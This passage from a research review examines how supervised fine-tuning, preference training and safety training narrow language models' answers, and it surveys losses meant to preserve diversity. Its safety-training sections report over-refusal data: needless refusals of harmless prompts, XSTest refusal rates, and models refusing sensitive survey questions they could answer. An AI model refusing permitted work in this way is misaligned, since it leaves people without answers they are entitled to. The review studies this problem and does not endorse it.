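They then added a single metaphor for each topic, using the test prompt as its instruction. In separate training runs, the added metaphor used the model's most common image, its second or sixth most common, or an implausible one involving food, such as a sandwich for time. The most common image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. The sixth most common reached only 1% to 12%, and the food images never appeared.

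Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Fortier and colleagues repeated the two extreme conditions while training all the weights. This table gives the share of answers that used the top image, with the first column of percentages worked out from the changes they report:

| Topic and top image | Format only | One example with the top image | One example with a food image |
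|---|---|---|---|
| Time, river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia, photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt, shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language, map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope, seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. But multiplying the odds by the same factor could produce both results. Raising "river" from 57% to 90% multiplies its odds by 6.8. If "sandwich" started at one in 10,000, the same factor would raise it to about seven in 10,000, and it would probably not appear in 100 samples. The top-p setting of 0.9 would also tend to remove it.

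The model started using the implausible sandwich metaphor after training on five to seven copies of it, while a single copy was enough for the river. Even seven copies made up less than 1% of the training set. In the example, multiplying the odds of "sandwich" by 6.8 five times would raise its probability from one in 10,000 to about 59%. The starting probability is invented, and the effects of copies may not compound so neatly, but the arithmetic illustrates why there need not be a sharp line between amplifying an image and introducing it.

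The last column of the table also complicates the conclusion. The model never reproduced the food metaphors, yet training on them lowered the top image's share for every topic. The small drops for doubt and hope could easily be chance, but the drop from 79% to 32% for nostalgia is too large to be sampling error. In the LoRA runs, the average share fell from 39% to 32%. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied tuning data would directly solve the problem, but these figures suggest it might help. Repeating the training with several random seeds would test whether the drop is reliable.

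### Prompting base models to answer like assistants

If the preferences exist before tuning, a prompt should be able to bring them out. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete sentence openings such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The models compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

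This table lists the most common image for each base model with the assistant-style opening, next to the favourite of the Llama model after format training with LoRA:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B, format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
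| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

So narrowness can appear without any post-training, at least for some topics, though time is an extreme case. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the source of the time prompt. A re-analysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), found a river in 90.2% of them. It also compared 12 topics and found time among the least varied on every measure. On the other four topics in the table, the most common image appeared in 16% to 56% of answers.

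The contrast with the plain prompt may also be somewhat overstated. Completions of the plain prompt often didn't follow the "[topic] is a [image]" pattern, so the extraction program sometimes missed the main image. Fortier and colleagues treat this messiness as part of the greater diversity, but a model can phrase one idea in many ways.

The favourites often changed after fine-tuning. Llama's base model and its format-trained version had the same favourite for time and doubt but different ones for the other three topics. Olmo 3's base model favoured the thief, while the printed samples from its tuned versions all used the river. The prompts were not identical, which may explain some of the changes, but if fine-tuning only revealed narrowness already in the base model, the favourites should have stayed the same.

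Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several competing preferences and that the context determines which one appears. Their tests with example metaphors support this. After three conventional examples, such as love as a drug, 82% of the base model's metaphors for time used a river, 17% a thief and 1% anything else. After three less conventional examples, rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, while the other 71% were spread over 26 images, none with more than 16%. The base model could therefore produce both a narrow and a broad distribution for the same topic, and tuning may influence which one users get.

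### Nudging a base model

Yang and colleagues studied the same idea using the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. Tuning reduces it most at the start of an answer, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2. They propose that tuned models begin with stylistic words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations already present in the base model.

To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B answer general requests. Wherever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word, and then the base model continued. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly after them. The drop is unlikely to be due to the Instruct model being more capable, since it is the smaller model.

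But the drop has other possible causes. The method replaces the base model's choice where the model is least certain, so it directly removes some of the widest branches. The branching factor also tends to fall as a text continues, even without tuning. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a text with random tokens in a separate experiment, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued, in both base and tuned models. A useful control would take the nudging words from a small base model instead of a tuned one.

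Even with that control, nudging would show only that a base model becomes predictable after an assistant's words, not that it then favours the same answers as a tuned model. The metaphor experiments give some reason to doubt that it does.

### Removing the chat template

The reverse test removes from a tuned model's prompt the cues that training attached to assistant replies. Chat models normally receive requests in a template, whose markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same requests with the full template and as bare instructions. Across nine tasks, the bare instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the embedding diversity of completions on ROCStories, a set of short stories, rose from 0.19 with the full template to 0.38 with bare instructions.

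Replacing the markers with meaningless ones in the same layout gave less variety than the bare instruction, and so did using only plain-text labels for the user and the assistant. The weights were the same throughout, so tuning had not erased the broader distribution, and the context still determined how much of it the model used.

Some of the regained variety came at the cost of what tuning had taught. Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the Tülu 3 instruction data, once with a template and once without:

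| Training and test format | Diversity, ROCStories | Diversity, WritingPrompts | Grade-school mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 26% | 18% |
| Template in both | 0.365 | 0.425 | 39% | 31% |
| Template in training only | 0.474 | 0.551 | 24% | 16% |
| No template in either | 0.398 | 0.526 | 44% | 31% |

When the template-trained model received bare instructions, its stories became more varied, but its scores in mathematics and instruction following fell slightly below the base model's. The unfamiliar format seems to have suppressed much of the tuning's effect, including its benefits. The model that never used a template kept its accuracy and showed most of the extra variety on WritingPrompts, but less than a third of it on ROCStories.

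Yun and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the template's structure. But the ROCStories result suggests that a mismatch between training and test formats explains part of the gain, since a model trained without a template was also fairly narrow when tested in the format it was trained on.

### Training towards one side of a value question

The strongest evidence that tuning can create a preference comes from Dierking and colleagues. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each decision has two reasonable actions that reflect opposing values, and the set covers six value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave 12 runs per model.

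They measured three things on questions held out of training: which side the model chose by default, whether it followed instructions to answer from either side, and whether it could recognize which answer matched a described side. To pass the last two tests on a question, the model had to succeed for both sides. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 with SFT:

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After retraining on recognition |
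|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50% is an average over runs in both directions. In individual dimensions, the model often began with a clear lean that training reversed. Dierking and colleagues call the dominance of one side "default collapse" and the failure to follow instructions "steerability loss". Both carried over almost completely to questions about work and family, which they had excluded from training, so the model had learned a general preference and not just the answers to particular questions.

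The model lost less of its steerability than the multiple-choice results suggest. When it wrote its own answers, a judge rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. When the model was told to argue against the trained side, its average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after, still on the requested side. Its default answers also shifted a lot towards the trained side, from 4.00 to 6.09, although it had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

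In the final step, the researchers retrained the collapsed models only on questions about which answer matched a described side. The models regained recognition and steerability after a few updates, but their default mostly stayed where the one-sided training had put it. The models had evidently kept the information needed to represent the other view. However, recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that kind of prompt.

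The link between recognition and steerability was weaker on political survey questions. Before training, the model recognized both sides on only 13% of them. One-sided training raised this to 33% while lowering steerability from 46% to 31%. So losing the ability to recognize the other view can't be the only cause of the drop in steerability.

### How strong the training has to be

The same study also varied the strength of RLHF training, and the results relate to the metaphor experiments. In four of the six dimensions, a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) left the model's default on the side it had favoured at the start, whichever side the reward model preferred. The trained side won 57% of questions on average at that setting, compared with 90% at β = 0.02 and 92% at β = 0.001.

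This roughly follows the formula for the optimum, in which a reward gap must exceed β times the logarithm of the initial odds to reverse a preference. One reward model separated the two sides by a median of 0.42, and its run had switched to the trained side by β = 0.02. Another separated them by 0.08, and its run did not switch until β = 0.005. The results at weak pressure are less reliable because those models gave little probability to either permitted answer.

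Dierking and colleagues also tested the effect of disagreement in the preference data. When they reversed the preferred side on a quarter of the training questions, the majority side still won 93% of the held-out questions at β = 0.001, about the same as with unanimous data. Even with a 55/45 split, it won 70%. As Slocum and colleagues predict, training can turn a modest majority into near-total dominance.

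### Whether the findings conflict

The two groups asked for very different changes, which may explain why Fortier and colleagues' results seem to rule out what Dierking and colleagues produced. Both answers to a CDEval question were plausible to begin with, while a sandwich was an extremely unlikely image for time. Reversing a 70/30 preference requires multiplying the odds by about 5, while raising a one-in-10,000 image to even odds requires multiplying them by 10,000. One added example multiplied the odds of the river by 6.8 and those of the top images for doubt, language and hope by 2.6 to 3.5, but it did not raise the odds of the photograph.

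The training signals also differed in consistency. In the metaphor experiments, the model saw the added example 14 times, once in each pass over about a thousand others. In the value experiments, every example favoured the same kind of answer. After only 48 updates, each on one question, the average rating of Llama's free-form answers had moved from 4.00 to 5.54. The total amount of training therefore matters less than how much of it favours one kind of answer. Both results fit the explanation that weak or rare signals mostly strengthen existing preferences, while consistent ones can overturn them.

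Dierking and colleagues' experiments show what tuning can do, but not what it usually does. Ordinary instruction data contain many kinds of request and rarely push a model in one direction as consistently as the data in these experiments. The experiments also use "base" to mean any model before their own tuning, and one of the three base models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been post-trained.

For *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories and had a judge label features such as genre and location. The stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among tuned models. In their own SFT runs, variety fell as the number of training examples rose, and the models that fitted the tuning data most closely wrote the least varied stories.

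Springer and colleagues infer that SFT passes the narrow range of topics in its data on to the model. But the same trend could appear if SFT only revealed narrowness already in the model, because more examples also train the model more thoroughly to write like an assistant. Karouzos and colleagues found that a second round of SFT on different data restored some variety, which suggests that the data has an effect, though the second dataset differed from the first in several ways.

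Imitation could also explain why Olmo 3's usual metaphor changed from the thief to the river. Other models wrote many of its SFT answers, and most models in the *Artificial Hivemind* collection usually produced the river. If Olmo 3's data contained many river metaphors, tuning would have replaced the base model's usual metaphor with that of the models it imitated. Nobody has checked this, but the data are public, so researchers could count the river metaphors and retrain the model without them.

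For a more general test, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same requests, keeping the style and format of the answers the same but changing which answers are most common. They could then compute the exact probability of each candidate answer before and after training, under several prompts. If each copy came to favour the most common answers in its own training data, fine-tuning would be creating the preferences. If all the copies came to favour the same answers, the base model would be the more likely source.

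## What safety training does to the distribution

Safety training could narrow a model's answers in the same ways as other fine-tuning, but it is the hardest stage to study separately because developers mix its examples with other training data. Safety and non-compliance prompts made up about 12% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts and 15% of its DPO prompts, according to the counts in *Tulu 3* (2024).

Removing the safety datasets from Tülu 3's SFT data doesn't fully isolate their effect, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of the remaining answers, and those probably include some refusals. An 8B model trained without the safety datasets still scored 74.7 on a group of safety tests, compared with 93.1 for one trained on the full mix.

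### Intended narrowing and spillover

For most harmful requests, the valid answers are refusals and safe redirections, so training should move nearly all the probability to them. This narrowing is intended and raises validity. Spillover is any change the same training causes in responses to harmless requests. The model may refuse them unnecessarily or answer them with less variety.

These two kinds of spillover affect the distribution differently. In the earlier example, the valid answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose training adds a needless refusal with probability 0.30 and shrinks everything else in proportion. Validity falls from 0.90 to 0.63, and the refusal now outranks B and C, which is an order fault, but diversity among the valid answers stays at 0.64. If training instead moved probability from B and C to A, diversity would fall without any extra refusals,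 so counting refusals would not detect the change.

The Olmo 3 32B Think model became safer and more restrictive between versions 3.0 and 3.1. Ettinger and colleagues report that its score on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded requests, rose from 25.6 to 71.7. Its score on the harmless prompts in the same set fell from 99.7 to 92.3.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out that safety evaluations reward uniform answers, but uniformity on social topics can erase minority views. It cites a finding that reward models trained for safety give lower scores to African American English. With a small KL penalty, even a slight difference in reward could make answers in that dialect rare.

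The paper also notes that researchers widely attribute uniform writing to safety-driven post-training, but the evidence for this is weaker than the consensus suggests. One study the paper cites, by Kirk and colleagues, compared SFT with RLHF on general instructions and summaries, so it measured the effect of preference training rather than safety data.

### Refusals and their first tokens

Refusals are more predictable than harmful answers, at least in models that have had safety training. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave four such models 1,000 adversarial prompts and measured the average entropy per token of their replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy was 0.477 in refusals and 1.161 in harmful answers, which correspond to branching factors of about 1.6 and 3.2. In the other three models, the entropy of refusals was lower by between 0.37 and 0.50.

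Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of internal safety beliefs. They also offer a simpler explanation, that training repeats a few refusal patterns until the model concentrates on them. They didn't test any model from before safety training, so their data can't show how much of the gap that training caused. A base model might also write refusals with low entropy, since refusals tend to use stock phrases. Comparing refusals with ordinary helpful answers would be more informative, because the harmful answers came from unusual prompts that might raise entropy by themselves.

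The training objective affects where in the answer the distribution changes. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse harmful requests. They measured the KL divergence from the original model at each token position on harmful prompts. DPO and negative preference optimization, which only penalizes harmful answers, mainly changed the distributions at the first few tokens. SFT changed later positions much more when its data included refusals that begin partway through an unsafe answer. These later changes may come from those examples rather than from the SFT loss, because the examples directly train the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer.

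Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a result that helps explain why early tokens matter so much. Let *s* be the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the text so far. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and leads to a safe answer with probability *q*ᵢ, a small change in its logit has this effect:

$$\Delta s \approx p_i\,(q_i - s)\,\Delta z_i$$

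Suppose a reply is equally likely to begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". Replies that begin with "Sorry" are safe 98% of the time, and those that begin with "Sure" are safe 2% of the time. Raising the logit of "Sorry" by 0.1 raises *s*, the probability of a safe answer, from 0.50 to about 0.524. Once the model has written "Sorry, I can't", almost any next token leads to a safe answer. If a next token has a probability of 0.5, and its probability of leading to a safe answer, *q*ᵢ, is only 0.01 above *s*, raising its logit by 0.1 raises *s* by only 0.0005.

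DPO also changes the model less once the safe answer is well ahead, because its gradient shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows, even if the safe answer's own probability is still low. Zhao and colleagues found that when a safe answer followed unsafe text, DPO left the safe answer less probable than it had been in the original model. This matches the drop in the probability of chosen answers that Mouiche and Bahi measured, and it means some probability must have gone to text outside the training pairs.

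### Varied refusals

Safety training can be effective without teaching a model to refuse in the same words every time. Huang and colleagues gave base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B a short round of general instruction training, then fine-tuned them separately on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety rates. During further training on ordinary instructions, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when they started from the same safety rate.

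Their theory predicts this pattern. In the theory's simplest form, the pull away from safe answers grows with the sum of the squared token probabilities among those answers. At the first position, this sum is 1 if every safe answer begins with the same token and 0.25 if the answers begin with four equally likely tokens.

Huang and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, but they claim only that the results are consistent with the theory, because they could not measure the pull directly. The datasets may also differ in more than variety. A fixed template can't address the details of a request, for example, and the model might learn more about which requests are harmful from specific answers. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to vary the refusals in their training data and suggests that some of the narrowing on harmful requests is unnecessary.

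### Safety data and harmless requests

*Tulu 3* provides the closest available test of spillover from safety training, a run that left out the safety datasets. None of the eleven non-safety scores, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following, changed by more than two points. The team concluded that safety data was largely independent of the other skills. They also found that including harmless prompts similar to ones a model should decline helped prevent needless refusals.

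Most of these scores depend on whether one answer is good, so they would hardly change if the model's good answers became more alike. HumanEval is a partial exception because it counts the programming problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Its score was 86.2 with the safety data and 84.5 without it, a difference of about three problems. This result gives no sign that the safety data reduced useful variety, but HumanEval is a very weak test of that.

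In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured variety. They trained LLaMA-7B by SFT on general instructions, then applied PPO, DPO and the related methods ORPO and KTO, using a mix of general and safety data in which just over half the examples were safety examples. On held-out harmless instructions at temperature 1, a combined diversity score was 0.469 after SFT and between 0.459 and 0.485 after the second step.

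The combined score hides a drop in embedding diversity because it also includes a measure of distinct word sequences. Embedding diversity alone fell under every method except ORPO, so the answers became more similar in meaning. The training method changed at the same time as the safety preference data was added, so the setup doesn't isolate the effect of that data, although Janiak and colleagues say it does. To isolate it, they would need to train the same models with each method on general preference data alone.

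Zhao and colleagues' results on refusals are more reassuring. DPO cut the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer from 58% to 11% on one test set, while the model refused about 2% or less of ordinary instructions. XSTest is a harder test that detects excessive refusal using prompts that merely look harmful. On it, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B went from 40.9% before their training to 39.6% after SFT and 45.6% after DPO. Longer training often reduced needless refusals, so safety training does not inevitably cause them.

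Shen and colleagues went further and rewarded low entropy directly. They used reinforcement learning on 15,000 safety-related prompts to train models to favour their own most predictable replies, which were mostly refusals. After training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 99.1% of adversarial prompts, up from 84.3%, and its scores in mathematics, programming and general tasks rose slightly. Rewarding predictability seems especially likely to reduce variety elsewhere, but they did not test whether the model's stories or random choices became more repetitive.

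Nobody has measured order or shape calibration on harmless prompts in two models that differ only in their safety data. Tülu 3's training data are public, so researchers could train one model on the full mix and another on the same mix with ordinary examples in place of the safety ones. They could then compare the exact probabilities the two models assign to random numbers and the ranks they give to labelled tokens in stories.

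### Withheld and erased answers

A model that refuses a harmless question may still favour good answers whenever it does reply. If ρ is the probability of a refusal, the probability of any other answer *a* is

$$P(a \mid x) = (1 - \rho)\,P(a \mid x, \text{no refusal})$$

Safety training withholds an answer if it only raises ρ, the probability of refusal. It erases an answer if it makes that answer much less likely among non-refusal replies.

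In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 864 opinion survey questions. The models had to choose a value on a scale for each of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as domestic violence, gender equality and acceptance of LGBTQ+ people. Models with full post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

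They scored accuracy as 1 minus the distance between a model's answer and the country's survey average, divided by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 when the average is 3.4 scores 0.87. These are the results for Olmo 3 32B on the sensitive questions:

| Stage | Refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
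| Final | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled after SFT, but the remaining answers were no less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly blocks answers without removing the knowledge behind them, which they call an "alignment veto". The base model's high refusal rate probably comes from replies that failed to pick a value, since the model had not been trained to refuse.

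These figures alone can't rule out erasure, because a model could keep its accuracy by refusing the questions it would get wrong. As a partial check, the researchers compared only questions that Olmo 3 7B answered at all four stages. Accuracy on those questions still rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

For the refused questions, the researchers took the first-token probabilities of the valid scale values and rescaled them to sum to 1. Across the models, the average of this distribution scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the sensitive questions that the models answered. The full distributions were also closer to the survey responses. This is good evidence that useful information remained, but the two scores cover different questions. People may agree more on the topics that models refuse, which would make their answers easier to predict. On a broader set of 222 sensitive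 questions, the difference in average accuracy disappeared.

Human reviewers found that 27% of a sample of 500 responses labelled as refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Excluding the responses that were likely mislabelled slightly strengthened the main result, so labelling errors don't seem to explain it.

It is less clear that safety data caused the extra refusals. In Olmo 3 7B, DPO widened the gap between refusal rates for sensitive and benign survey questions. But *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO also made unsafe answers to harmful requests more common in both the Instruct and Think series. In the Instruct series, SFT had already cut those answers from 39.0% to 3.0% on one benchmark. Stricter handling of harmful requests therefore does not fully explain the survey refusals, and other preference data may have contributed.

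Accuracy can also stay stable while the model's answers lose variety. A model that always gave a country's average opinion would score perfectly, even if it never expressed the disagreement within that country. The table therefore can't show whether later stages narrowed the range of views in the answers that remained.

Refusals do not explain every poor result. Zahraei and colleagues found that models often refused to answer 11 of the 29 sensitive questions but were fairly accurate when they did. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily and were often wrong, so fewer refusals would not have helped.

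## Changing the loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

To help a model keep more valid answers, a developer can replace cross-entropy, the usual loss in pretraining and SFT, or keep it and change the training data. Lowering the temperature makes long texts more coherent but raises log loss on human text. In principle, a model could write equally coherent long texts without this increase in log loss.

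### Lowering entropy without losing coverage

The proof comes from Cao and colleagues. They adjust each token's probability according to its future entropy, *H*, which is how uncertain the model would be about the rest of the text after choosing that token:

$$P_{\text{new}}(v) \propto P(v)^{1+\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha H(v)}$$

A positive α sharpens the distribution, as a lower temperature would, but it also penalizes tokens that lead to erratic text. Suppose a rare valid word and a stray symbol each have a 1% probability, but the future entropy after the symbol is 50 nats higher. At α = 0.1, the symbol becomes about 150 times less likely than the word. Changing the temperature would leave the two equally likely. The adjustment can therefore repair some order faults.

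It can also preserve a well-calibrated shape. When asked for a random US state, a model with perfect shape calibration makes "New" four times as likely as "Texas". Halving the temperature raises that ratio to 16. Setting α = 1 sharpens by the same amount, but "New" has a future entropy of ln 4 because four equally likely states begin with it. The second factor divides the probability of "New" by four, so the ratio stays at 4.

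The procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position, it chooses the α that gives the lowest log loss on human text. It then samples continuations from the adjusted model, measures their entropy and trains a predictor of future entropy, which it uses to fit α one position earlier. The best α cannot raise log loss, because α = 0 returns the original model. At the best α, a token's negative log-probability plus its future entropy has the same average whether a person or the model chose the token. The model's entropy therefore matches its log loss, apart from a gap that depends on the predictors' errors.

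This procedure is impractical as written because it needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token. A 1,000-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 50 million predictors, each trained on repeated samples. Looking only a few tokens ahead would take less compute but weaken the guarantee. The proof also assumes that a model can learn to predict future entropy accurately, which Cao and colleagues leave for later experiments to test. Even if a model can do this, the proof guarantees only the total entropy, not the shape of the distribution.

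### Reshaping cross-entropy during pretraining

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with a single step. The model picks a token and receives a reward of 1/*p* if the token matches the text, where *p* is the probability it gave that token, and 0 otherwise. On average, this produces exactly the gradient of cross-entropy. They then replace the reward for the correct token with

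$$r = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{b}}$$

Setting *b* = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. When *p* is 0.5, the reward is 2 under cross-entropy, 2.28 at *b* = −0.25 and 1.63 at *b* = 0.5. A negative *b* concentrates probability on the correct token, and a positive one leaves the distribution flatter. Separate runs used a reward of −0.1 for wrong tokens outside the model's top 100 or +0.1 for wrong tokens inside it. The −0.1 reward pushes the tail down about 10% harder than cross-entropy does.

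They pretrained models of 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Three of the models then went through midtraining and reinforcement learning on mathematics. All settings reached similar perplexity, and at 1 billion parameters the average benchmark score was between 31.1 and 31.6 for all three values of *b*.

The differences were larger after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained with *b* = 0.5 began reinforcement learning with more entropy but lost it early, and their answers became much shorter. Models pretrained with *b* = −0.25 had higher average and majority-vote accuracy and solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts. Penalizing the tail also worked well and clearly beat cross-entropy in the 10-billion-parameter model.

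This is the strongest evidence against keeping a model as broad as possible at every stage. But entropy includes the tail of the distribution, so a model can lose entropy without losing good answers. The lower-entropy models solved more problems when given repeated attempts, which suggests that they kept enough useful alternatives. The result therefore weakens the case for raising entropy in general, but not the case for preserving valid answers. It also comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so it may not apply to stories.

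None of these rewards directly addresses order faults. The tail penalty depends only on rank, so it penalizes a valid token like "Darth" in the earlier story example the same way as a typing error.

### Flattening the target in supervised fine-tuning

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose an SFT loss called GEM. Compared with cross-entropy, it takes more from the leading token and less from the rest:

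$$L_{\text{GEM}} = -\ln P(y) + \sum_v Q(v) \ln P(v), \qquad Q(v) \propto P(v)^{1/0.7}$$

Here *y* is the token in the training example, and training treats *Q* as fixed when it computes the gradient. In the earlier example, the valid answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, and the invalid answers X and Y have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. If the training example is B, a cross-entropy step of size 1 lowers the logits of A, C and X by 0.70, 0.05 and 0.08. GEM lowers them by 0.84, 0.02 and 0.04, so it reduces the logits of both the valid answer C and the invalid answer X less than cross-entropy does.

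*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proves that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed at a temperature of 0.7. The optimal probabilities are therefore the training data frequencies raised to the power 0.7 and rescaled to sum to 1. For the earlier frequencies of 70% tea, 25% coffee and 5% cocoa, they are 61%, 30% and 10%. Tokens that never occur in that context still get zero, whereas raising the temperature of a finished model also increases the probability of tokens in its tail. The optimum keeps the order of the frequencies, so GEM mainly changes the shape of the distribution.

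When the training data has only one answer per prompt, GEM and cross-entropy have the same optimum, which puts all the probability on that answer. GEM can keep more variety than cross-entropy only because training stops before reaching that optimum.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of requests with answers written by other models. Entropy was 0.76 after GEM and 0.42 after cross-entropy. The GEM model solved 82.5% of HumanEval's programming problems at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% for the cross-entropy model. Single attempts succeeded about 33% of the time for both. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy.

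Part of GEM's gain may be equivalent to the effect of raising the sampling temperature. Training at a temperature of 0.7 and sampling at 1 resembles training at 1 and sampling at about 1.43. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two approaches differ in practice because training stops early. Comparing GEM with a cross-entropy model sampled at 1.43 would show how large the difference is.

### Losses designed for recall

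Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, start from the finding that a higher temperature often fails to make a model cover more of the reference data. One of their losses, c-Div, multiplies each token's cross-entropy by a weight that grows as the model's probability for that token falls:

$$L = -\,\bar{P}(y)^{\,1-a} \ln P(y)$$

The bar means training treats the weight as fixed. Setting the gradient to zero shows that, at the optimum, the model's probabilities are proportional to the data frequencies raised to the power 1/*a*. The experiments mostly used *a* = 1.4, which gives a power of 0.71, so c-Div has nearly the same target as GEM.

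Another of their losses, λ-PR, excludes a token once its probability passes a threshold. With their settings for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, the threshold works out to only about 0.2% for a 500-token text. Training therefore raises a token's probability only when the token is very unlikely.

For stories, Verine and colleagues defined precision as the share of generated stories that resemble the reference stories, and recall as the share of reference stories that resemble the generated ones. In Olmo 1B, the λ-PR loss raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 while precision stayed at about 81. In Llama 3.2 3B, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0, but precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9. They note that their losses can be less stable than cross-entropy.

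Their programming results are harder to interpret because, for these tasks, they defined recall as the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts minus the share solved on the first attempt. This number can rise simply because first attempts get worse. For Olmo 1B on short Python problems, λ-PR raised it from 36.6 to 48.1, but first-attempt success fell from 42.0% to 6.4%. The share solved at least once, which is the sum of the two, fell from 78.6% to 54.5%. On the same problems, c-Div raised the share solved at least once from 47.8% to 51.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

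Klypa and Cherednichenko compared several of these losses on the same data. They also tested focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)^γ and so pays less attention to tokens the model already predicts well. At γ = 2, a token with a probability of 10% gets about 40 times the gradient weight of one at 90%. Their own loss, TOFU, applies the focal weight *g* to GEM's tempered cross-entropy:

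$$L_{\text{TOFU}} = -\,g(p)\,\tau \ln P_{\tau}(y), \qquad g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \ln p$$

*P*_τ is the model's distribution at a training temperature τ below 1. These are the results for OLMo-2 13B, which had no earlier post-training, after SFT on the Alpaca instruction data. Quality is a judge model's score from 0 to 5, and a lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording:

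| Loss | Stories, Self-BLEU | Stories, quality | Short requests, Self-BLEU | Short requests, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

With TOFU, stories were about as varied in wording as the base model's and much higher in quality. The λ-PR model produced the most varied text, but its quality was too low to be useful, so Klypa and Cherednichenko left it out of most later tests.

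TOFU made answers more varied but less accurate on average in grade-school mathematics. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of grade-school problems at least once with TOFU, compared with 81.7% with cross-entropy. But its average success rate was 46.8% with TOFU, compared with 60.1% with cross-entropy. On the harder Minerva problems, TOFU raised the share solved at least once from 30.9% to 38.6%, and the average success rate hardly changed.

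### A sparse loss for training and softmax for sampling

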